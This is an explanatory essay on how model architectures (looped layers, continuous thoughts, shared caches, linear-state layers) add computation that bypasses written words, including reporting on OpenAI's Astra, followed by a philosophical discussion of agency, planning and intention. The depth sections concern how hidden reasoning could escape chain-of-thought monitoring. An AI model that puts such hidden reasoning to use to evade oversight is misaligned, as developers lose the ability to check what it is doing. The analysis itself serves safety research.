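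Training is harder because each position needs the finished hidden state of the position before it, and processing every text one token at a time would be very slow. Wang and colleagues run the whole text through the network in parallel, shift all the hidden states one position to the right, and run the text again with those states as extra input. They use a single pass for the first three quarters of training and two or three passes after that, which raises the training computation to between 1.28 and 1.5 times the usual amount. In one experiment that trained with at most two passes, the feedback became unstable when it ran for longer than in training.

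The table shows results for models with about 1 billion weights after they had also learned to follow instructions. MATH-500 is another maths test, and HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests. The full-bandwidth model trained on 400 billion tokens using 1.5 times the usual computation.

| Test | Ordinary model, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, feedback off | Full-bandwidth, feedback on | Feedback on, prompt processed twice | Ordinary model, 1 trillion tokens |
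|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 68.4% | 68.1% | 70.7% | 73.1% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.4% | 45.4% | 49.0% | 48.8% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval | 44.9% | 45.7% | 46.4% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| MBPP | 40.3% | 40.2% | 41.4% | 42.3% | 41.9% |

Switching on the feedback in the same trained model raised scores by 0.7 to 3.6 percentage points and slowed generation by only 2.3%. The gains are modest, and Wang and colleagues have not tested larger models. Before instruction training, the feedback also often shortened the model's written reasoning. This effect was weaker afterwards, possibly because the training examples spelled out every step.

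Wang and colleagues say that their design adds no asymptotic depth during generation, while Sheffield and colleagues count it among the designs that could increase opaque depth enormously. Both are right, because the first claim is about total depth and the second is about depth that bypasses words. An ordinary transformer generating 1,000 tokens can already chain 1,000 passes, but each pass is linked to the next through a word. The full-bandwidth transformer adds a second chain through the hidden states. The total depth stays about the same, but the part that bypasses words grows from one pass to 1,000.

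This design also has state in the sense that the ordinary transformer lacks, because its cache can be rebuilt exactly only by processing the generated tokens in order. But Wang and colleagues came close with three parallel passes. On four maths solutions averaging 420 tokens, the rebuilt cache differed from the original by about 1.2% and led to the same most probable next token 99.88% of the time. Three passes can follow the feedback across only a few tokens, so the model apparently made little use of longer chains of feedback in these solutions, even though the design allows them.

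### Thoughts in place of words

Meta's COCONUT (2024) reasons without writing words. It feeds its final hidden state, called a continuous thought, back in as the next input for as many steps as the designer allows, then returns to writing text. If the model takes 1,000 of these steps, its opaque serial depth is 1,000 times that of one pass. For a model as deep as the 1-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, that would be a depth of about two million serial steps by Sheffield and colleagues' count.

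Discarding the words also removes a convenient way to train the model. Ordinary text provides a correct next token to learn from at each step, but nobody can write down the correct vector for an intermediate thought. Wang and colleagues kept the tokens partly for this reason, though they concede that their model may need more of them to reach an answer. A related method, soft thinking, feeds back a weighted mixture of the vectors for several likely words. Nobody could read this mixture as text, even though it is made from words, so Sheffield and colleagues treat it like a continuous thought.

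Whether such vectors are unreadable is partly an empirical question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the logit lens might translate continuous thoughts into words. If it did so reliably, each thought would count as a readable output, and the opaque depth would fall to that of a single pass. The filler-token experiments give some reason for hope, since they recovered most intermediate values from hidden activity. But the intermediate values in those tasks were already known, which makes a translation much easier to check.

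### Layers with a linear state

Some recent models replace part of their attention with layers that carry a running state, mostly from the state-space model Mamba and the DeltaNet family. These layers resemble the classic recurrent networks in the growth table, but their update is linear, so a parallel computation can combine the steps in pairs.

Suppose each update multiplies the state by a 128-by-128 matrix. Multiplying two such matrices takes 8 steps, one for the products and seven for the sums. Combining a million of them in pairs takes 20 rounds, or 160 steps, whereas applying them one after another would take 8 million. Opaque serial depth depends on the shallowest equivalent circuit, so the lower figure applies even though software usually runs these layers token by token during generation. Sheffield and colleagues therefore class the increase in depth as moderate. They find that the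 open model Kimi-K3, which uses DeltaNet-style layers, has noticeably more depth per layer than standard transformers.

The main benefit is that the state stays the same size as the text gets longer, while an attention cache grows. The drawback is that a fixed-size state has to compress or discard earlier information. Wang and colleagues point out that designers combine these layers with ordinary attention, which compensates for the linear update's limits. The extra depth also does not guarantee better state tracking. In the training experiments described earlier, even improved DeltaNet designs had low accuracy on long sequences of rearrangements of five objects.

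### What is known about Astra

About two days before OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, also called looped layers. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, the report described an approach similar to that of Geiping and colleagues. Kahn writes that the loop covers only part of the model.

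OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours that the depth of the computation graph in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and promised more detail about the architecture later. He did not say whether Astra has loops. Kahn, however, reported that OpenAI researchers said the company limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Raschka, writing about a week after the release, thought it very likely that Astra was looped but called this an unconfirmed rumour. Sheffield and colleagues also attribute the claim only to "some reporting".

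A factor of two still allows a substantial change. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra runs its loop three or four times, assuming the underlying network is shallower than GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues add that OpenAI's models just before Astra may also have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

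More depth could plausibly explain much of Astra's progress on answering questions without written reasoning. The same post cites a finding from open models that the time horizon doubles with every 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. At that rate, doubling the depth would lengthen the horizon about sixfold, which is roughly the increase that the AI Security Institute measured. However, the post describes the finding as uncertain and expects an extra loop to help less than extra layers with their own weights. Raschka attributes most of Astra's success to better training methods and data.

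The report alarmed safety researchers because developers read a model's written reasoning to check what it is doing. OpenAI reports in its system card that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Raschka notes that this decline in monitorability mostly coincides with shorter, less informative reasoning, and doubts that looping is the cause. More capable models make fewer mistakes and so need to write less. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol to reach similar results, but few people would call Sol's reasoning more hidden because it is shorter.

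In another post, Raschka argues that repeated layers add hidden computation just as other layers do. A model that runs 32 layers twice has the same depth as one that runs 64 layers once, so at equal depth there is no special reason to worry about the loop. Ryan Greenblatt is concerned that a company might be able to increase the number of loops with little or no further training, whereas making an ordinary model deeper means training a new one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not.

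The published models give mixed evidence about how far the number of loops could be increased. Geiping and colleagues' model runs well with 64 loops, twice its average in training, but the gains level off. The larger looped models use only two to four loops, which their developers chose for efficiency. None of these models is close to Astra's size, so they may be a poor guide to what OpenAI could do.

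### When loops share a cache

The number of loops per token limits opaque depth only if information cannot flow from a late loop of one token into an early loop of the next. This holds in a looped model with a separate cache for each loop, because each loop reads only what the same loop stored for earlier tokens. The longest chain still has only as many layers as a single token goes through, which is 132 in the example with 32 loops.

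Geiping and colleagues also tried a way to save memory that changes this. They gave each token a fixed number of cache entries and let later loops overwrite earlier ones. With 16 entries, loop 17 replaces what loop 1 stored, so the next token's first loop reads the result of the previous token's loop 17. The next token's own loop 17 builds on that result and overwrites what its loop 1 stored, and the token after that can continue from there.

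Each token can therefore add 16 loops of four layers, or 64 layers, to a single chain. After 1,000 tokens, the chain could be 64,000 layers long without passing through a word. Sheffield and colleagues confirm that depth in this variant grows in proportion to the number of tokens, as it does in a classic recurrent network. The model would still have to write tokens to lengthen the chain, but those tokens would not have to contain the reasoning.

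Geiping and colleagues found that sharing the cache saved memory with no measurable loss in performance on GSM8K or a test of conversation. They had not trained their model with a shared cache, however, so it could not have learned to use the longer chain. When Nanbeige's developers shared the cache between their model's two runs, the cache took half the memory but the model performed worse, and they released the version with separate caches.

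Pachocki's statement does not describe how Astra stores its keys and values. The factor-of-two limit rules out this kind of growth if "the depth of the computation graph" covers the whole chain across a generated text. If it covers only the computation for one token, Astra could meet the limit while its opaque depth still rises with every token it writes.

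## Whether an output chosen without planning is an action

Whatever its depth, a single pass of a chess network produces a move and stops. The pass is over before the opponent replies, and the network may not have represented any reply. It is tempting to conclude that the move is not something the network does at all. As an argument:

1. An action requires choosing in view of consequences.
2. A feed-forward network only maps inputs to outputs.
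3. So the outputs of a feed-forward network are not actions.

The second premise is too weak to support the conclusion. A chess program that searches millions of positions also maps an input (the board) to an output (a move), and it takes consequences into account. The premise has to mean that nothing between input and output represents or compares consequences. That claim covers only a single pass. A language model can write down several options, work out in its text where each leads and then pick one, so the argument doesn't apply to the generation loop as a whole.

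### Acting for a reason

The most widely accepted philosophical account of action supports part of the first premise. Elizabeth Anscombe laid its foundations in 1957 and Donald Davidson in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, both held that an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. Suppose a man flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar he doesn't know about. This is one event with three descriptions. He flips the switch and turns on the light intentionally. He alerts the burglar unintentionally, but alerting the burglar is still something he does.

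On this account, to act intentionally is to act for a reason, which Davidson took to be a desire paired with a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives the example of Larry, who goes to Gus the Barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. Larry may also want cream soda and believe that Gus sells it. According to Davidson, the haircut is Larry's reason for going because his desire for one and his belief that he could get it there caused him to go.

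The desire and belief also have to cause the movement in the right way. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief give him a reason to loosen his grip and cause it to loosen, yet he doesn't let go intentionally. Two identical movements can therefore differ in whether they are actions, depending on how they were caused.

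Acting for a reason involves a belief about consequences, in Larry's case a belief about what going to Gus will achieve. But Larry needn't compare barbers or picture the haircut. It is enough that his desire and belief cause him to go. Anscombe didn't require a prior mental cause. On her account, an action is intentional if it makes sense to ask the person "Why?", and "for no particular reason" is an acceptable answer.

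Whether a chess network has beliefs and desires is a separate dispute. Daniel Dennett held that we should attribute them whenever doing so helps to predict behaviour. An opponent can better predict a strong chess network's moves by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed the undefended queen, whether or not it searches. Most supporters of Davidson's account also require internal states that really represent the outcome and the means to it. Davidson thought that only beings with language have beliefs and desires.

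### Habit, skill and spiders

People often act without planning. They change gear, improvise jazz and answer questions in conversation without first working out what each movement will lead to. Some philosophers conclude that such skilled behaviour needs no mental representation of goals, only trained responses to the situation.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the standard account reply that they never required conscious deliberation. They add that skilled movements usually serve the person's wider goals. A driver changes gear without thinking, but does so as part of an intended trip to work. Habits therefore show only that a single action needs no planning of its own, not that a system that never plans can act. A chess network playing without search has no plan for the game that could give its moves a purpose.

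Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1978 that the difference between a spider moving its legs and someone else moving them is the same as the difference between a person raising an arm and having it raised. An explanation of this difference therefore can't depend on abilities that spiders lack. He argued that a movement is an action if the creature guides it, which means that some mechanism belonging to the creature would correct the movement if it went off course. The mechanism doesn't have to intervene, and nothing has to happen before the movement.

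The guidance account also has problems. If a physiotherapist moves my arm gently enough that I could stop the movement, I seem to have the required control, but the physiotherapist is the one moving the arm. A thermostat also makes corrections when the temperature drifts, so it matters whether the guidance belongs to a creature.

A feed-forward network needs more than one pass to guide an action. Each pass ends before its output has any effect, so the network can't correct that output. But a network that controls a robot arm receives a new camera image many times a second, and each image shows what the last command did. The network can then correct the arm's course without an internal loop, because it gets feedback through the arm and the camera. Frankfurt's account therefore gives no reason to require recurrence inside the network, but it does rule out treating a single pass as a guided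 action.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes at least four levels: involuntary behaviour, goal-directed activity such as the spider's, intentional action, and the autonomous action of self-conscious agents. The first premise is plausible for the two highest levels if "in view of consequences" is read loosely enough to cover Larry, but it is hard to defend for the spider's level.

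Some accounts of minimal agency, the weakest condition for being an agent, include even simpler systems. Barandiaran and colleagues proposed in 2009 that bacteria are agents because they regulate their exchanges with their surroundings in ways that keep them alive. Their account requires a metabolism, so it excludes all existing artificial systems, including those that plan.

### When "action" is only a name

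Computer scientists use the word "action" much more freely. AI textbooks call any system that receives inputs and produces outputs an agent, and call its outputs actions. The simplest design is the reflex agent, which applies fixed rules to its current input and ignores earlier ones. A robot vacuum cleaner might follow the rules "if the floor here is dirty, clean it" and "if it is clean, move on". Calling what the robot does an action doesn't imply that it has a goal or knows what cleaning achieves. A feed-forward network that receives only the current position is a reflex agent, however complex its rule is.

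In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) studies a small learning system that Hans Briegel and a colleague introduced in 2012. He calls its results outputs because they need not be actions in any substantial sense. In one game, an attacker shows a left or right arrow and then moves in that direction, and the system has to block it. The system responds at random at first, but rewards for successful blocks gradually strengthen the correct response to each arrow.

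Räz argues that an agent must control what it does, and that it can acquire control only by learning. On this view, as a system learns, its designers give up control and the system gains a rudimentary form of it. Briegel's paper compares the simplest kind of animal learning to a reflex agent whose program changes slowly over time, though the reflex itself runs quickly. The paper claims that this kind of learning can't explain more complex behaviour, which requires a creature to recall past experience without immediately acting on it. Chess networks show that a reflex shaped by slow learning can produce much more complex behaviour than this claim suggests.

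There is a good case for calling a trained network a policy, not an agent, until someone has found out how it chooses. Researchers were using the word "agent" by 1995, long before today's large networks, so its use is no evidence that a given training method produces systems that plan. Some methods may do so more often than others. If a reward arrives only at the end of a long task, a network has to learn steps that help only later, which might favour internal goals. Training that checks every output is less likely to produce them. But this is a guess about what networks tend to learn, and it can be confirmed only by examining the inside of a particular network. The word "policy" doesn't rule out planning, since it also covers a system that runs a long search before each choice.

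### Dretske's criteria and Butlin's test

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, argues that for one family of systems the word "agent" is correct. He is looking for the difference between the simplest agents and things that are not agents at all, and he starts from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. In Dretske's theory, an output of a certain type is an action if it meets three conditions:

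- The system has internal states that are correlated with some feature of its environment.
- The system learns to produce the output when it is in those states.
- It learns this partly because the states are correlated with that feature.

A bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. If the bird eats the pellets and they taste good, it learns to peck whenever it is in that state. This connection between the state and pecking forms because the state correlates with the presence of red pellets. Dretske concluded that the state then represents red pellets, and that a simple kind of thought governs the pecking.

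Dennett objected that it isn't clear why learning should be necessary, when evolution or a designer could set up the same connection. Butlin grants Dretske the learning requirement, partly because without it, things that don't seem to be agents would count as agents. One example is a thermostat, which has a state that correlates with low temperatures and switches on the heating. Another is the scarlet gilia, a plant that changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer.

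His own objection is that the theory is still too permissive. AlexNet, the eight-layer image classifier, meets all three conditions. Training gives it a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas, and strengthens the link from that pattern to the label "panda" because of that correlation. Like a heart, AlexNet has a function that it can perform well or badly, but it does not pursue any goal.

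AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct output. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward, and its output affects what input comes next. Butlin's example is DQN, a network from 2015 that learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. DQN estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, meaning the total reward to expect after taking that action. After each action, training moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

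R + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new situation, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards.

Suppose a system playing a game can either end it by picking up a coin worth 3 points or open a door, which earns nothing but leads to a treasure worth 10. Let γ be 0.9, with all estimates starting at zero and each correction applied in full. The first time the system takes the treasure, the error is 10, so the estimated value of taking it becomes 10. The next time the system opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimated value of opening it becomes 9. From then on, the system prefers the door to the coin.

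When the trained system opens the door, it only needs to find that 9 is more than 3. It may have no representation of the treasure. It still opens the door because of what opening it leads to, since the treasure influenced it during training. The first premise doesn't distinguish this way of choosing in view of consequences from planning. Butlin's test requires only that the consequences influenced the choice at some point.

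He calls this the instrumental view. An entity is an agent if learning has taught it to respond selectively to its inputs, and if that learning was sensitive to instrumental value. In other words, the learning used information about how outputs change later inputs, and it worked to increase reward over a whole series of steps. Whether a system plans turns out to be a different question:

| System | Looks ahead when choosing? | Agent by Butlin's test? |
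|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | No | No |
| DQN | No | Yes |
| R-Max, which learns how its environment works and computes the best sequence of steps | Yes | Yes |
| A planner whose programmer supplied the model of the environment | Yes | No |

The last row excludes a chess program whose programmers wrote both the rules and the method for judging positions, even if it searches millions of positions before each move. The program has learned nothing, so in Butlin's view it lacks independence from its designers. He also excludes systems that learn which of several slot machines pays best, because pulling one lever doesn't change the choices available next time.

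The test does not require recurrence. DQN is an ordinary feed-forward network, and it remains an agent even after its developers freeze its weights, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning.

Butlin considers defining action instead by what happens at the moment of choice, such as reasoning. He objects that this would make it hard to distinguish DQN from AlexNet, since neither does much reasoning before it responds. A defender of the first premise could accept that neither acts. Butlin's objection has force only for someone who already thinks DQN is an agent, and his main reason for thinking so is that DQN shares something important with systems such as R-Max. Both choose outputs for what they lead to, though they do the necessary computation at different times.

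Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, gives planning a larger role. He concludes that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which search forward with a model of their environment can do what we may reasonably call acting for reasons. On this view, the first premise's planning requirement applies to this more demanding kind of action.

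### Criteria that require a model

Other writers put the dividing line where Butlin puts his second step. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* describes a model-free system as one that stores only the expected value of each action, as DQN does, while a model-based system also predicts what its actions will bring about. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) counts a system as an agent only if it can model the outcomes of actions it might or might not take. *Refinement of active inference agency ontology* discusses a scheme that divides behaviour into reactive, sentient and intentional kinds, and places model-free learners, including deep Q-learning, in the reactive class.

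The view at the other extreme is that a model-free system can have intentions. Psychologists often contrast fast, automatic thinking with slow, deliberate thinking, and a network such as DQN has only the fast kind. But a driver who brakes for a child intends to stop, even without deliberating first, so intention might also be fast and habitual. This is more plausible because many psychologists doubt that the two kinds of thinking are cleanly separate. Still, the everyday idea of intention includes some planning and some grasp of cause and effect. It also includes sticking to a course of action over time, which a single pass cannot do.

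According to *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning compares model-free learning to habits and model-based learning to goal-directed behaviour. If people's habits count as actions, this comparison supports counting DQN's outputs as actions too, unless habits count only because they serve goals that the person also has.

The criterion closest to the first premise comes from work on the risks of AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) wants to identify systems that might seek power as a means to something else. He calls the relevant ability agentic planning. A system with this ability uses a model of how its actions affect the world to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by its own criteria. His standard examples are human, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco, whereas pulling a hand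 off a hot stove is closer to a reflex.

Carlsmith doesn't require any particular algorithm. A system qualifies if what it does fits this description closely enough to justify the same predictions. The planning may concern a single action, and the system need not plan in every situation. AlphaZero and MuZero, a later program that learns its own model of a game, both qualify, but thermostats and balls rolling downhill do not.

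Carlsmith leaves two cases open. AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, carries out long and flexible strategies, but it isn't clear whether it represents their long-term results. A language model such as GPT-3 might plan when it produces text, but its output alone may not show whether it does. Writing a plan doesn't count as planning by itself, since a model that completes the sentence "The following is an excellent business plan" hasn't used a plan to choose what to do.

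### Two chess networks with the same moves

Suppose one chess network learned from moves Stockfish had labelled, and another started with random moves and learned from the results of games against itself. Both are feed-forward and play without search, and after training they choose the same move in every position. The case is only slightly idealised, since the transformer trained on Stockfish's labels and an older Leela network had almost equal ratings without search. The table applies each account to the two networks, and to the second one when a search program guides its play.

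| Account | Learned from labels | Learned from self-play | Self-play, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Only if it has beliefs and desires | Only if it has beliefs and desires | Only if it has beliefs and desires |
| Frankfurt | Over a whole game, if at all | Over a whole game, if at all | Over a whole game, if at all |
| Dretske's three conditions | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Butlin, minimal agency | Not an agent | Agent | Agent |
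| Butlin, action for reasons | No, unless it searches internally | No, unless it searches internally | Yes |
| Carlsmith, agentic planning | Depends on what happens inside | Depends on what happens inside | Yes |

Only Butlin's minimal agency distinguishes the first two networks, and it does so entirely by their history. Butlin considers a system trained by supervised learning to copy either the best move in every situation or the recorded behaviour of a reinforcement learner. In his view, the copy isn't an agent, because its own learning took no account of the moves' consequences. Those consequences explain why the labels are what they are, but the copy would have adjusted its weights in the same way whatever the labels were about.

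Judging identical behaviour differently has precedents, though it may seem strange. Davidson's climber shows that philosophers already accept this for human movements, and biologists accept it for functions, since what an organ is for depends on why natural selection preserved it. Butlin also accepts the most awkward consequence, that a perfect copy of an adult human formed by chance in a swamp would not be an agent at first.

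Real chess networks are harder to classify. Leela's policy also learns from a target for each position, which comes from a search. The whole cycle of playing, searching and retraining is still reinforcement learning, because the network's choices affect which positions it meets and the results of the games feed back into its training. But the 2026 Leela network learned from games that an earlier network had played. On a strict reading of Butlin's test, the earlier network was an agent and the newer one is its copy. That difference matters little for predicting how the new network will behave.

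Butlin denies that language models trained only to predict text are agents, because their outputs never affect their later inputs during that training. They do read their own output when in use, but on his view this doesn't make them agents, because they had no opportunity to learn to exploit it. Today's leading models also go through reinforcement learning, often on long tasks in which they use tools and see the results. That training appears to make them agents by his test.

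The test gives a less clear result for a model that receives one reward for each complete reply. If its outputs are single tokens, each token changes the next input and the reward comes at the end of the series, so the model passes. If its output is the whole reply, nothing follows it, and the case looks like that of the slot machines. Butlin treats whole sentences as the outputs of translation systems, so he would need further argument to rule out the second description.

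### What look-ahead does to the second premise

Some networks represent consequences within a single pass, so the stronger form of the second premise, that nothing inside a pass represents or compares consequences, is false for them. The patching experiments on Leela's networks found representations of moves two or more turns ahead, and disturbing these representations changed the move the network chose. The network's choice therefore depends partly on a representation of what could happen after the move.

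This may satisfy the first half of Carlsmith's criterion, having a model of where actions lead. The evidence is weaker for the second half, choosing actions by how good their outcomes are, because the experiments on pairs of candidate moves did not clearly show that the network compares them. The network could still count as a planner under Carlsmith's "close enough" standard in positions where treating it as one gives the right predictions.

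If actions require look-ahead, some of a chess network's moves may be actions while others aren't. The network might represent the mate that follows a sacrifice, then recognise a familiar opening in another game and play the usual reply without looking ahead. The sacrifice would be an action and the reply wouldn't, although the same weights produced both in the same number of steps. People also plan some of what they do, such as taking a trip, and do other things without planning, such as pulling a hand away from a hot stove. But we still say that an experienced chess player who recognises the right move at once has made a move.

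A network can also represent a consequence without choosing because of it. In the puzzles that Leela's network solved in its middle layers and then got wrong, the look-ahead still worked, but a preference for safe moves outweighed it. A defender of the first premise would have to say which of these influences made the move the network's choice, and the phrase "in view of consequences" is too vague to settle that.

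Looking ahead wouldn't make the label-trained network an agent by Butlin's test. He considers a language model that predicts each word partly by examining which words could follow it. If it does this only to make its prediction more accurate, he says, it still isn't an agent, because it isn't trying to influence what comes next. A chess network might likewise look ahead only to predict Stockfish's score more accurately. The patching experiments used Leela's networks, so they don't show whether the transformer trained on Stockfish's labels looks ahead at all. If it does, its internal computation could be very similar to that of a network trained by self-play, and Butlin would have to base the whole distinction between them on how they were trained.

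Changing what counts as success would tell us more about whether an output is an action than counting how many moves ahead a system looks. *Agency from a causal perspective* treats adaptation as the most important mark of goal-directed agents, which do things for reasons. Suppose the rules of chess changed overnight so that giving checkmate lost the game. A programmer could change one line in a search program, and it would avoid giving checkmate from the next move on. A Leela network running without search would keep sacrificing pieces to reach checkmate until its developers retrained it, because its only input is the positions on the board and its weights fix which outcomes count as good. A language model can read the new rule in its context, so it has the information to choose differently even in a single pass, but it would still have to apply the rule within a fixed number of layers.

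## Memory and the question of which system acts

A language model that reads a new rule can change its choice at once, but the network keeps no record of having chosen after the forward pass ends. People's decisions usually last longer. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Michael Bratman describes an intention about the future as a commitment that shapes what a person later thinks about and does.

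### Intentions that last

Bratman gives the example of his own intention to fly back to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention settles whether he will go, but he still has to decide how to get to the airport. An afternoon limousine would get him there, but he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out without weighing its merits. He then compares a cab with a bus. If he decides to take a cab at 6 p.m., he will normally try to get one then.

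The intention also resists reconsideration. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and finds that the tickets cost more than she expected. She might pick the concert if she thought it through again, but it can still be reasonable to go in, because thinking again takes time and may upset other plans. She would have to reconsider if she learned that she couldn't get in. Bratman adds that people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider and mostly rely on habit.

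Donald Davidson compared such an intention to an "interim report" on what seems best given present information. A person has no general reason to follow it once that information proves wrong. Bratman thinks this comparison underrates the stability of intentions, because people can't think everything through at the moment of action and need to coordinate their plans with each other and with their own later steps.

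A feed-forward network that receives only the present situation can't hold an intention of this kind. This is one reason the chess transformer trained on Stockfish's labels could switch from one forced mate to another.

Bratman, David Israel and Martha Pollack turned the theory into a design for artificial agents in 1988. Cariani (2024) explains in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that the design stores intentions as data, next to beliefs and desires. A filter discards options that conflict with the stored plan, and an override restores some of them for proper comparison. The override has to take less computation than the comparison, or the agent might as well decide everything afresh.

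In amortised planning, a trained network can produce a good choice in one pass that takes little computation. This weakens the argument that agents need intentions to save effort. Coordination is still needed, because choices that are good individually can work badly together.

### A series of momentary decisions

Some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that lasting intentions explain much. The conference paper *Memory, Reinforcement Learning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2026) calls their view proximal and Bratman's distal. On the proximal view, which it attributes to Chandra Sripada and to reinforcement-learning models of the brain, every decision is about what to do now. Someone who spends half a day assembling furniture keeps choosing the next step, and the choices fit together because the facts and rewards stay much the same. Memory only supplies information about those facts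 and rewards. On the distal view, memory also has to retain the decision itself and protect it from passing temptations.

The paper tests the two views on an unpleasant job that someone must do before Friday and can put off each day. The longer she waits, the greater the risk that something will prevent her from doing it. Psychological studies show that people can plan to do such a job early in the week and then do it.

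Suppose, using invented numbers, that she counts the burden of the job as 10 if she does it today and 6 if she does it on a later day, and that waiting from Monday to Tuesday adds a risk she counts as 2. On Sunday, the burden is 6 for either day, so she plans to do the job on Monday to avoid the risk. On Monday, waiting reduces the burden by 4 and adds only 2 in risk, so she puts the job off. She will carry out Sunday's plan if she keeps to that decision, but not if she decides afresh each day.

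The paper considers three replies from reinforcement learning and rejects them all:

- Her action reveals her true preferences, so doing the job on Monday can't really have been the costly option.
- She has learned a general policy for such cases, because postponing is too costly in the long run.
- She has simulated the early action in advance, which lets her treat a whole series of steps as one unit.

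The appeal to revealed preferences is weak because it would fit anything she did. The learned policy is a better reply. If it makes her carry out earlier decisions without reconsidering them, it serves much of the function that Bratman assigns to intention, though she must still remember what she decided.

Two other papers from the same conference disagree about Bratman. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* argues that planning means simulating where actions lead, and that people therefore choose ends and means together instead of fixing the end first. *Beyond Deliberation* (2026) defends a hybrid. It points out that a standing intention can exclude an option the person would value highly, which a mechanism that only ranks options by value can't do. But it argues that stored intentions change without deliberation. A career plan can lose its appeal over several months as disappointments stand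 out more in memory, so human commitments are less fixed than the contrast with machines suggests.

Both sides can accept the point in *Diachronic Agency* (2022) that nobody can act directly at a distance in time, so momentary actions have to sustain every long project. They disagree about what each momentary action draws on. For a language model, what it draws on depends on how much of the surrounding system we count along with the model.

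### Fixing a software fault

Suppose a language-model agent has to find out why an online shop's invoices are sometimes a penny out. In the industry, an "agent" is a model inside a program that lets it read and edit files, run tests and keep notes. The model finds that the shop stores prices as fractions of a pound and rounds them in different places. It considers adding another rounding step to the invoice code, but decides to store every price as a whole number of pence.

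The chosen repair requires changing the code for baskets, invoices and refunds. The model writes the decision and the three parts in its notes, changes the basket and invoice code, and marks both as done. By then the text no longer fits in the context, so the surrounding program removes the oldest part, including the comparison of the two repairs. The model rereads its notes and starts on refunds.

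Each pass contributes one token, so an edit of 300 tokens takes 300 passes. But a pass can represent more than the token it contributes. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) tested Bratman-style conditions on a 64-layer coding model, using 253 prompts that each listed two to four sub-tasks. They found 122 attention heads whose combined output encodes the next sub-task.

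The researchers inserted this output into a separate run of the same model and asked it what operation was under way. Its answer matched the coming code about 60% of the time when they took the output from the end of the previous line, and over 90% of the time when they took it from the indentation of the new line. A second language model judged the matches and gave credit for partial ones. Inserting the output into a program in another language made the model carry out the same operation in up to 96% of cases.

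The encoding stayed recognisable while the model wrote the code. This is puzzling because a later token can use an earlier result only in a higher layer, so passing a result from token to token soon uses up the layers. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task, compares it with the code so far and works out what remains, rather than carrying the goal forward. When they changed what the heads read from the task description partway through a sub-task, the model switched to a different sub-task. However, the prompts supplied the sub-tasks, so the experiment doesn't show how well models stick to their own plans.

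In the shop example, the plan is in the notes, partly in the half-changed code and, for a while, in the context. The weights contain general skills, such as how to convert pounds to pence, and any habit of following notes.

Deleting the notes makes little difference while the context still contains the decision. If the notes and the context are both gone, the model can inspect the code, see that two parts use pence and one uses pounds, and probably infer what work remains. But it no longer has the reasons for rejecting the rounding step, so it might undo the finished work and try rounding instead.

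A false entry could do more harm than a missing one. If someone wrongly marks refunds as done, the model may skip them. The old refund code would then read 1,999 pence as £1,999 and refund that instead of £19.99. If the shop has a test for refunds, it would expose the mistake.

The table applies Bratman's conditions to three systems: the network running a single pass, the network running in its text loop, and that loop with tools and notes.

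| Condition | One pass | Text loop | Loop with tools and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settles a later action | No | While the decision is in the context | While the context or notes contain it |
| Raises problems about means | Can represent the next step | Yes | Yes, and can check the files |
| Filters out conflicting options | Only if the context contains a plan | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Controls conduct when the time comes | No, the pass has ended | Only what it writes | Yes, it can edit the code |
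| Resists reconsideration | No | Depends on the model's habits | Depends on the model's habits and the program's rules |

The loop with tools and notes is the best candidate for the system that commits to a plan and acts on it later. The text loop may be enough for a short task that fits in the context. A single pass can help carry out a plan, but it has no later actions that a commitment could guide. Designs that carry hidden state between tokens could in principle store a decision outside the text.

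Resistance to reconsideration is the hardest condition to establish. The software agent can correct its course whenever it reads a test result, and a network guiding a robot arm can do the same with each camera image. These corrections do not show that either system resists reconsidering its plan, because a system can adapt very well while changing its plan at every step.

### Whether a note can hold a commitment

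In *Memory and Commitment to Do*, the philosopher Thor Grünbaum raises the strongest objection to counting notes as the right kind of memory. He discusses Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new long-term memories and leaves himself written instructions. When Shelby reads "Find him and kill him", he can't tell whether it records a present intention, one he has already carried out, or an order meant for someone else. He has to interpret the note and decide whether to act on it, which reopens the question that an intention is supposed to keep closed.

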